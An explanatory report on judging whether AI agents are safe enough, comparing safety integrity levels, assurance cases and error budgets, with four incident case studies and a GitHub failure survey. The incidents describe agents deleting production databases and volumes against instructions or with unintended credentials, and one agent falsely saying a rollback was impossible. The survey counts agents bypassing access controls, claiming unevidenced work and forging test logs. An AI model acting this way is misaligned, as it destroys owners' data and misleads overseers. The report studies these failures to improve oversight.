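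IEC 61508 mainly concerns harm to people and the environment. But *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice of the draft third edition from the British standards body BSI, says engineers can also use the standard to protect equipment or products where a failure would be costly. A cloud company could apply the same division to a control that blocks the deletion of a database.

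Civil aviation engineers translate "not expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type" into a ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A failure at the permitted rate would have about a 6% chance of happening in that time.

AI developers usually report accuracy, which is hard to compare with these targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a railway paper, contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with SIL 4, which it equates to one failure in 100,000 years. It gives this gap as the reason railways do not use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The gap is real, but accuracy is measured per judgement and the SIL 4 figure is measured over time. A camera system that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour,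 360 of them wrong at 99% accuracy. Many of those errors may be harmless, or the next image may correct them. An engineer has to find out how many lead to a hazard before comparing the system with any SIL.

### Why the level governs how engineers develop software

Software failures are systematic, which means they result from design mistakes. Unlike a relay, software does not wear out. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020.

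Measurement is also impractical at the higher levels, because an annex to IEC 61508 would require 4.6 billion failure-free hours to support a SIL 4 claim with 99% confidence. The standards therefore use the level to fix how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls this approach "Production Excellence". In the car industry's version, ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The ratings determine the level, which sets the rigour and independence of the work, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

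Standards differ on whether software can be given a meaningful failure rate. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, says that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. A safety integrity level (SIL) of 3 for software therefore mostly describes how the software was developed.

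Inferring low risk from a careful process depends on three assumptions. The requirements must be right, because verification only checks the software against them. Engineers must be able to tell from the design how the software will behave. The new product must also resemble earlier ones closely enough for their good record to apply to it.

In 1993 the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini judged that this approach "falls far short of providing the assurance needed" for airliners. Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years of service, no airliner was lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. That is strong evidence for aviation's practice as a whole, which also includes trained pilots, backup systems and conservative design. It doesn't show how much the software process contributed, and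 a company that skips most of that process cannot claim the same record.

### Where a learned component breaks the scheme

In the earlier example of an AI agent that may restart the servers of a hospital's appointment system, the hospital can describe the environment because it knows its servers, staff and busy hours. It can require that at least four of the six servers keep running, and check that rule against other hazards, such as a restart in the middle of a backup.

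The first difficulty is specifying the system. For a conventional restart script, engineers would list the conditions under which it restarts a server. The hospital uses a language model because the agent has to interpret error messages that no one anticipated, so nobody can list all the conditions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, lists the lack of an advance specification first among verification problems.

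Verifiers can't tell what a model will do by reading its design because, as Khlaaf explains, the design determines how the model learns, not what it will learn. Conventional review is still useful for the software that runs the model. Khlaaf cites a case in which a "not a number" error in such software caused uncontrolled acceleration. But even flawless software will carry out a model's bad decision.

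Tests are also less informative for neural networks. With conventional code, verifiers measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. For the most critical aircraft software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. Coverage is useful because a program's branches correspond to the different things it can do. In a neural network, almost every input passes through much the same multiplications and additions, so a single request can run nearly all the code without testing more than a small part of the network's behaviour.

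The company that trains a general-purpose model gets stuck at a much earlier step than the hospital, because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model in a hospital, a bank or a power station. It therefore cannot describe the environment, find the hazards or validate the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that work to the developers of each application. They advise model developers to study representative uses and the worst cases in detail, and to ask which general claims about a model would help those who build on it.

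The hospital's evidence may also come to describe a model that the hospital no longer runs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can update a model without giving the system's owner any say.

Engineers are left with methods that treat the model as a black box, such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think that these methods deliver "very low confidence" and that more of the same testing would not make an everyday component suitable for critical use. They recommend an architecture in which other components compensate for the model's weakness. One example is a guard, a simpler, well-assured component that checks the model's actions.

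### Khlaaf's case against borrowing the methods wholesale

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, thinks AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. Some use failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and what would happen as a result. It suits hardware whose parts fail at random and at known rates, but it tends to miss failures that arise from the design or from how parts interact. Khlaaf expects most AI failures to be of this kind.

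Methods from software safety fit better, but Khlaaf sees two obstacles. First, engineers cannot determine a tolerable risk for each hazard when a model's failures are novel, vary from run to run and are hard to measure. Second, many techniques for building confidence in software, including formal proof and comprehensive testing, do not apply to learned models, and equivalents are missing or unfinished.

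The objection about measurement is too sweeping. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents fail on repeated tasks, and Di Francesco and colleagues put a price on a weld-inspection model's errors. Khlaaf's objection is strongest for kinds of failure that nobody has tested for. Both teams worked with a fixed set of tasks, so neither could say how often such failures would occur.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended. An automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Similarly, a cloud agent might be assigned to remove unused storage and forbidden ever to delete the only copy of a record, and it could break that rule even while carrying out its task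 perfectly.

Khlaaf would limit the claim by assessing every AI system within a defined operating envelope that covers its application, users and interfaces. Makers of automated cars similarly define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work, such as a motorway in clear weather. The envelope makes hazard analysis feasible for the hospital's agent, but it doesn't supply the missing specification or make the model readable.

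### What the standards bodies allow

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards. Those standards can be fully applied to class I. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into class II or III, even though the code libraries they run on may be class I.

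What engineers may do with each class depends on the role of the AI.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety system, making decisions or only helping, as with diagnostics | Existing standards | Further requirements | No adequate method known |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety system | Existing standards | Further requirements | No adequate method known |
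| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Further requirements | No adequate method known |
| D | Is isolated from the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A to C, the model must finish learning before it goes into operation. An AI assistant that writes code for an emergency shutdown system would be at level B, although it does not control the plant directly. The valve controller at ENEOS, the Japanese chemical company, probably belongs at level C, because its performance affects how often the interlocks have to act. Class III models are allowed only at level D, so a plant that uses one must separate it from every safety function.

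The third edition of IEC 61508 incorporates these classes. In the draft scope that BSI published, the standard applies to class I software. It applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the scope gives no maximum SIL for that combination. For class III, a SIL can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could then truthfully advertise a class III model as running on SIL 3 hardware, although the level would be no evidence about the model's decisions. The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" a component has achieved.

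Voting on the final draft of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The final text of the software part reached the approval stage in June. The 2010 edition applies until IEC publishes the new one.

BSI says the reason for TS 22440 is that existing standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists part 3, a set of example applications, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. Engineers who want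 to put a class II model in a safety function therefore depend on a specification that was still partly in draft that year.

The car industry is further along. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but perform inadequately, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*) adds guidance on AI, from data quality to the evidence for an assurance argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the three fit together. ISO 26262 still applies to the vehicle as a whole and to any AI component that is not itself a model, while engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 to assign AI-related safety requirements to the AI system. This allows manufacturers to use learned models in safety-related functions if they can make the assurance argument. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for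 a separate part on definitions and concepts.

In September 2026 Chinese state media reported that China would lead work on a further standard with the United States, because existing ones contain only general principles. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes a project researcher, Li Bo, who gives the permitted failure rate for automated driving as one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The new standard is to divide that allowance among the AI subsystems. The figure is ten times the highest rate in the SIL 1 range, so it would be very lax if every incident were dangerous, but no one can judge it until the standard defines "incident".

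In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended its machine learning guidance, which already covered AI that assists people, to AI that works alongside them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee to draft a development standard for machine learning. The limit on catastrophic failures applies whatever technology performs the function.

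### Assurance cases and recorded doubts

An assurance case gives the decision-maker a top claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of these. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to show both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. For example, a team might be 95% confident that a system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which means the team expects one in twenty such claims to be wrong.

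Lee and colleagues explain why AI is hard to fit into this format. A traditional safety case assumes that the same input produces the same output and that the design stays fixed between reviews. AI developers discover some abilities only after training and often have no agreed correct answer to test against, so they tend to compare the system with a baseline instead. That comparison has the same weakness here as in the French railway rule.

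Bloomfield and Rushby worry about complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires engineers to record doubts, called "defeaters", next to the claims they challenge, and either refute each doubt or accept it openly as a residual risk. Refuted doubts stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the team dealt with it.

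Suppose the hospital claims that its agent will never leave fewer than four servers running, and the evidence is 500 simulated incidents without a violation. One doubt is that two copies of the agent might each see five healthy servers and restart one at the same time, leaving only three running. The hospital can refute this by allowing only one restart at a time. Another doubt is that the provider will change the model, which the hospital can address by staying on one version and repeating the tests before any update. The doubt that a real outage may look unlike all 500 simulations is much harder to refute. The hospital has to accept it as a residual risk or reduce what the agent can do.

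Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what people conclude from it. The simulations measured 500 successes, while the hospital wants to know about live incidents. To judge how much evidence E supports a claim C, engineers can use the measure

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Say a safe agent would pass a demonstration 95% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that the agent was safe should be only 54% sure after a pass. If an unsafe agent would pass just 5% of the time, the same result should make that person 95% sure. A demonstration that nearly any agent would pass is weak evidence, however well it goes.

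Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument based on a system's design stronger than one based on probability. For people who fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb, the fact that its core lacks enough fissile material is a better answer than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. By the same reasoning, "the agent has no permission to delete backups" is a stronger argument than "the agent has not deleted any in testing", provided someone has checked the permissions.

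The method calls for arguments that are "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. People still have to judge what is credible, and a team that never thinks of a hazard will not record a doubt about it. The method's developers call the available ways of putting a probability on a whole case "fairly weak". They cite long experience with critical systems in support of the method, but do not compare accident rates with and without it.

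A full case would be excessive for many cloud services. Bloomfield and Rushby would match the effort to the decision, based on how much harm a wrong approval could do before anyone noticed and whether people could then recover. A page of claims and doubts may be enough for an agent that restarts a test server. The hospital needs much more, because its patients could miss treatment before anyone traced the fault to the agent.

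## Reliability targets and error budgets in software operations

Operators of large online services use a lighter method than an assurance case. They decide in advance how much failure to allow, measure the live service against that limit, and change the service less when it fails too often. Google developed this method, which it calls site reliability engineering, and has published detailed accounts of it.

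A service level indicator is a measurement of how well a service performs, such as the share of requests it answers successfully. Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines a service level objective (SLO) as a target level for a service's reliability, which operators usually set for a month or a quarter. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits:

error budget = 1 − SLO

In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) gives the example of a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. With a 99.9% objective, it may fail 1,000 of them.

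### Why the target is below 100%

In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*, Google engineers credit Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering, with recognizing that 100% is the wrong reliability target for nearly every service. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, each further improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the one before and takes engineers away from building new features. Users also stop noticing improvements once a service's error rate falls below that of their internet connection, which typically fails on between 0.01% and 1% of requests. Google treats the target as a maximum too, because a service that far exceeds it could have changed faster or cost less.

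Suppose a service earns $1 million, and its operator considers raising the objective from 99.9% to 99.99%. The service would answer 0.09% more requests, worth $900 if every request earns the same. By Google's reasoning, the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. This is an ordinary cost-benefit comparison without ALARP's disproportion factor. It counts only the operator's revenue as a benefit and leaves out losses to others, such as a shop that loses a day's trade because of an outage.

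Product managers set the reliability objective, so it depends on the business. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower target than its office software because YouTube still needed to add features quickly. For the office software, which other companies depend on, a typical quarterly target was 99.9%, with contractual penalties for missing it and a stricter internal target.

### Spending the budget

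An availability objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime every 30 days. The 30-hour outage at PocketOS, the car rental software company, would have used up 1,250 days of that allowance, or almost three and a half years.

| Objective | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Time over which a 30-hour outage uses the whole allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 125 days |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 3.4 years |
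| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 34 years |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 342 years |

Thurgood's policy for an imaginary game service requires a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks to halt all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes. Google Cloud (2018) regards a freeze on new features as a last resort, and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability.

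The rule is lenient towards very long outages, because even a 30-hour outage stops counting after four weeks and the team can then resume its releases. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly lets the freeze end when the month resets. An error budget therefore limits how often a team can cause trouble, but not how much damage one failure can do. The impact tolerances of British banks do the reverse, limiting the damage from each failure but not the number of failures.

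The error budget also works only if someone enforces it. Google notes that reliability engineers need the authority to stop a launch. Google also allows a team to loosen its reliability objective, and so get a larger budget, if it is struggling to release features. That may be sensible for a video website, but a company could use the same freedom to excuse an unreliable AI agent.

### Small changes, gradual release and rollback

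Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood, so most practices that keep a service within its error budget concern how engineers make changes. Engineers keep each change small, which makes it easier to review and undo. Another engineer reviews it, and automated tests check it.

The team then releases the change to a small share of users before the rest, a practice known as canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If the fault lasts an hour, a full release uses the equivalent of 12 minutes of downtime, or 28% of a 43.2-minute budget, while the canary uses 36 seconds, or 1.4%. Software can compare the canary's error rate with the old version's and restore the old version if the gap is too large.

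A canary can miss faults that don't show up in the measurements or that appear only under heavy load. It also protects against faulty releases much better than against faulty commands. An agent can't try deleting a shared database on 5% of the traffic first, so the deletion affects every customer at once.

Teams can track how well these practices work with the change failure rate, the percentage of deployments that need a hotfix or a rollback. This definition comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which added a separate measure of rework in 2024. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, considers DORA's measures more important than ever now that AI writes code, since lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

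A steady change failure rate can hide a growing number of failures. A team that makes 100 deployments a month and has to repair 5% of them has five failures. If AI helps the team make 400 deployments, the same rate produces 20 failures, and the team would have to cut the rate to 1.25% to keep failures at five. In *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper published in May 2026, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that software organisations are aiming for this fourfold increase. They expect line-by-line review to break down at that volume, as tired reviewers approve changes without reading them properly. Rollback also gets riskier. If dozens of other changes have followed the faulty one, restoring the old version may also remove a security fix.

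### When an error budget fits an AI system

An error budget suits failures that are frequent, visible and reversible. Suppose an AI agent restarts web servers 2,000 times a month, and monitoring software checks whether each server is healthy five minutes later. With an objective of 99.5%, the agent may fail ten times. After the eleventh failure, it has to ask an engineer before each restart. Every failure shows up within minutes, another restart usually repairs it, and there are enough restarts to measure the rate. If the agent made 20 restarts a month, the budget would be a tenth of a failure. A single failure would exceed it, and a month without one would be weak evidence that the agent met the objective.

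Error budgets are a poor fit for permanent data loss. Google's *Data Integrity* compares a 99.99% objective for uptime with the same objective for data. The uptime objective allows about an hour of downtime a year, which most users would accept. The data objective allows 200 kilobytes of garbled data in a 2-gigabyte file, enough to make a database impossible to load. If an agent deletes a year of invoices that nobody can restore, a perfect record for the rest of the quarter does not make up for the customer's loss. Extra live copies don't help either, because a system that keeps them synchronised will delete the invoices from all of them.

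The leak of a secret also cannot be reversed. An agent that copies a database password into a public bug report may still succeed at its task by every measure the operator tracks. Google gives the example of an application that shows one user's private contacts to another. It advises taking the whole service down while engineers investigate, which deliberately uses the availability budget to stop a worse harm.

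In 2024 Treynor Sloss, who had argued against 100% reliability targets, co-wrote an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, acknowledging that error budgets have limits. Google's products now face some losses that "must never occur", including privacy breaches and data loss, and the article proposes "error budgets of zero" for these. No engineer can guarantee zero failures, so a zero budget makes sense only as a rule about priorities. Under that rule, a team may not accept a privacy breach in exchange for faster releases, however well the service is otherwise performing.

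Physical damage is a problem for the same reason. A model that sets a valve correctly 99.9% of the time may still rupture a vessel when it gets the setting wrong. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, which draws on interviews with staff who had worked in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, concludes that Google can use error budgets because in most of its products "lives are not directly at risk". On that reasoning, using AI in a chemical plant doesn't make error budgets suitable there.

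An error budget doesn't count errors that nobody notices. An AI agent might apply the wrong tax rate to one invoice in fifty while the billing service reports every request as successful. Google studied 19 of its own data recovery efforts and found that the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. Until then, the error budget would have looked healthy. The operator needs a separate check on correctness, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the tax tables.

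A failure shared by many services can also stay within each service's error budget. Suppose 100 services in one company use agents built on the same model, and an update makes all the agents misread a log message and shut down healthy servers. If every service is down for the same 40 minutes, no team exceeds its budget of 43.2 minutes, but customers lose all 100 services at once. Under Thurgood's policy, a team may keep working on new features if another team caused the outage and has frozen its own releases. When an outside provider's model causes the outage, the company can't order the provider to freeze its releases.

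Finally, the people harmed by a failure may have had no part in agreeing to the reliability target. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company's contracts with customers can include an availability target, so missing it may cost GitLab money. Such a contract does little for the customer's own users. Google's interviewees included people who had maintained an American emergency call system, where an outage can be fatal. An agent that reroutes calls could disconnect the emergency line for 40 minutes and still meet a 99.9% availability objective that the callers never agreed to.

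### Comparison with safety engineering

Error budgets and safety integrity levels both assume that some failure is unavoidable. Google writes of deciding how reliable "reliable enough" is. But the two methods differ in ways that matter when an operator borrows from one to govern an AI agent.

| | Error budget | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| What people count | Failed requests or minutes of downtime | Failures that could cause harm, and often near misses |
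| Who sets the target | The company's product managers | The operator, within limits from regulators and standards |
| When engineers gather evidence | Mostly while the service is running | Mostly before the system goes into service |
| What follows a breach | The service keeps running and the team pauses changes | The operator investigates, and may have to stop the system |

Service level objectives and safety integrity levels (SILs) count different things, so comparing their numbers directly is misleading. A 99.9% objective would be on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 if it were read as a probability of failure on demand. But most failed web requests harm nobody, and the objective doesn't show how engineers developed the software. An operator therefore can't use a good uptime record to claim a SIL.

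The stakes determine whether evidence of safety can be gathered in production or is needed beforehand. Google can tolerate discovering some faults in a canary release, and it deliberately causes real outages to test its defences. Aviation engineers use detailed simulators because a live test would put passengers at risk. An operator could reasonably test the limits of an AI agent in production, under supervision, if the agent can only restart copies of a web server, but needs evidence before giving an agent permission to delete the customer records.

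The freeze that follows a breach of the error budget stops engineers from releasing new software, but an agent that restarts servers or resizes databases isn't releasing anything. The agent can keep acting throughout the freeze unless the policy counts its write actions as changes. Even then, the usual exception for urgent problems could exempt an agent whose job is to respond to outages.

Google has begun to add methods from safety engineering to its own, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis based on Nancy Leveson's work. According to the USENIX article, Google's engineers take each command that a controller can issue and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. They also ask what would happen if the controller received false information.

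A Google outage in 2021 shows why the last question matters. An automated system reduced the computing quotas of services that weren't using all of theirs. It received a false, low usage reading for a critical service and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could object, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage. During those weeks the pending cut was a hazard, but it had not used any error budget because it had not yet caused a failure. A target for the quota system's success rate would probably not have helped either, because the system did what its designers intended.

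The article reports that STPA has since found hundreds of potentially harmful scenarios, and that each analysis took weeks of engineering time. It does not estimate how many outages this prevented. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), Google's standard book on the subject, devotes a chapter to safety engineering for software.

### AI agents with their own targets

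Google's 2026 white paper is the most detailed account by an operator of how reliability targets can govern an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, investigates the cause and chooses a remedy. It needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. To gain more independence in handling a particular type of incident, an agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate, measured against answers that human experts have verified. A general suggestion to "roll back" counts as wrong if the right remedy is to roll back a specific version of a program.

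Before the agent takes each action, software assesses the risk from current conditions, including the service's remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day. If the risk is too high, the software sends the action to an engineer for approval, even if the agent could normally take it alone. This is a better basis for autonomy than Microsoft's suggestion of watching an agent for a few weeks, because it tests whether the remedies were right and can withdraw the agent's autonomy at once.

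Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the success rate that Google requires or describe a separate error budget for the agent. Their published results mostly concern speed. For example, in controlled comparisons, a tool that only suggests the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. They don't report how often AI Operator's actions made an incident worse, which an outsider would most need to know to judge whether it is safe enough.

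Kurson writes in *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn't* that no AI lab has published a numerical service level objective for its agents or committed to an error budget. The article appeared on the website of Nobl9, which sells software for managing such objectives and so benefits from the criticism. Kurson's proposed measures include the cost of each task and how often users have to correct the agent. These would reveal an agent that wastes time, but could easily miss one that does damage while working quickly and cheaply.

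Software for giving AI agents an error budget already exists. The introductory example for *agent-sre*, an open-source toolkit on PyPI, sets a target of 95% successful tasks over 24 hours and an error budget of 5%. An agent that performed 200 tasks a day could fail at ten. The example records each task only as a success or a failure, so deleting a database would use no more of the budget than writing a poor summary.

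## How AI agents fail, in production and in tests

People involved in incidents have described how an AI agent's mistake reached live data, which helps an operator judge how an agent comes to delete a database. Researchers have also run agents repeatedly on the same tasks to measure how often they fail, and their results help the operator judge how often to expect such a failure.

### Four incidents

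In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create programs by describing them. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the production database, although Rabanser and colleagues note that its instructions forbade this. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could write to the production database because Replit did not yet keep it separate from the development database. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, but the loss could have become permanent if he had believed the agent.

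The second incident, in December 2025, disrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, change a system. Kiro deleted the system's environment to recreate it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It described a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and did not mention any lost data.

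The deletion at DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, happened on 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives the sequence:

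1. To save $5–10 a month, Grigorev put the new website into the same Terraform set-up as the course platform. The agent had advised keeping them separate.
2. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the command and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
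4. During the clean-up, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced the current one.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the clean-up by its first method. It proposed Terraform's "destroy" command, which it called "cleaner and simpler", and Grigorev let it run.
6. Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see.

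AWS support found a copy of the database that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Removing resources with the tool that created them is usually sensible, so a reviewer who read only the agent's proposal might well have approved it. To spot the danger, the reviewer would have had to check which state file Terraform was using.

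Other accounts of the deletion disagree about its cause. Fortune (2026) traced it to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, whereas OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, attributes it to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards. The entry also states that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data, although AWS had restored the database more than a week before the entry's date. Adding up losses from such collections therefore requires checking how each incident ended.

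At PocketOS, the car rental software company, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. Railway's API carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

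PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model generates such text after the event from the conversation so far. The API request is much better evidence. Crane draws a sounder lesson from the broken rules, which is that a model's written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

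Crane writes that customers could not restrict what a token was allowed to do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the API deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the API call was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

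In all three cases of deleted data, the owners eventually recovered it, but Grigorev and Crane relied on copies they had not known they could use. Their losses, a day offline and a weekend of manual work, are therefore a poor guide to how much someone else could lose from the same mistakes.

### Who has to be safe enough

The Financial Times attributed the Cost Explorer disruption to Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon called it "user error" and argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident at AWS. Both accounts have weaknesses, because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and Amazon sells both the coding tool and the cloud service.

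If the agent's choice was the cause, the agent has to be safe enough, and its developers would need to show how often it deletes an environment when a smaller change would do. If the role was the cause, the access controls have to be safe enough, and the engineers who manage them would need to show that no role permits more than its user's work requires. An operator who accepts Amazon's explanation could correct the role and keep using the agent, but one who accepts the newspaper's might withdraw the agent even after correcting the role.

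The two explanations are compatible, because an outage of this kind needs both a destructive command and permission to run it:

P(outage) = P(destructive command) × P(permission | destructive command)

Amazon's argument is good evidence that the faulty permission was necessary for the outage, but it doesn't show that the agent made no difference. Suppose an engineer with the faulty role would wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role once in 1,000. The agent would cause ten times as many outages for the same amount of work. If it also did five times as much work, it would cause fifty times as many. Amazon has published no figures of this kind. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which could catch a bad decision by a person or an agent.

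People assigned blame differently in the other cases. Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault" and described relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails against destructive actions. Abdelwahab said agents work from their interpretation of a task, which can drift, but also acknowledged faults in Railway's API and its process for creating tokens.

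Each party could truthfully point to somebody else's mistake. Each might also have found its own component acceptable if it had judged that component alone. The model was capable and had written safety rules, the API did what authenticated users asked, and the company followed its suppliers' normal set-up. The danger came from the combination, and PocketOS did not know that its token could delete anything. The operator is best placed to assess the combination because it connects the parts, but it can do so only if suppliers explain clearly what a token permits and where the backups are.

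### What users reported on GitHub

Four well-known cases can't show which failures are typical. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) drew a broader sample from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and users report problems as "issues". The researchers collected 16,586 issues about 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of these. The study counted only harm that arose during ordinary work, not from deliberate attacks.

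One report could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These were the most common:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Irreversible deletion without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting round access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or of the project's state | 89 | 16.3% |
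| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposing passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

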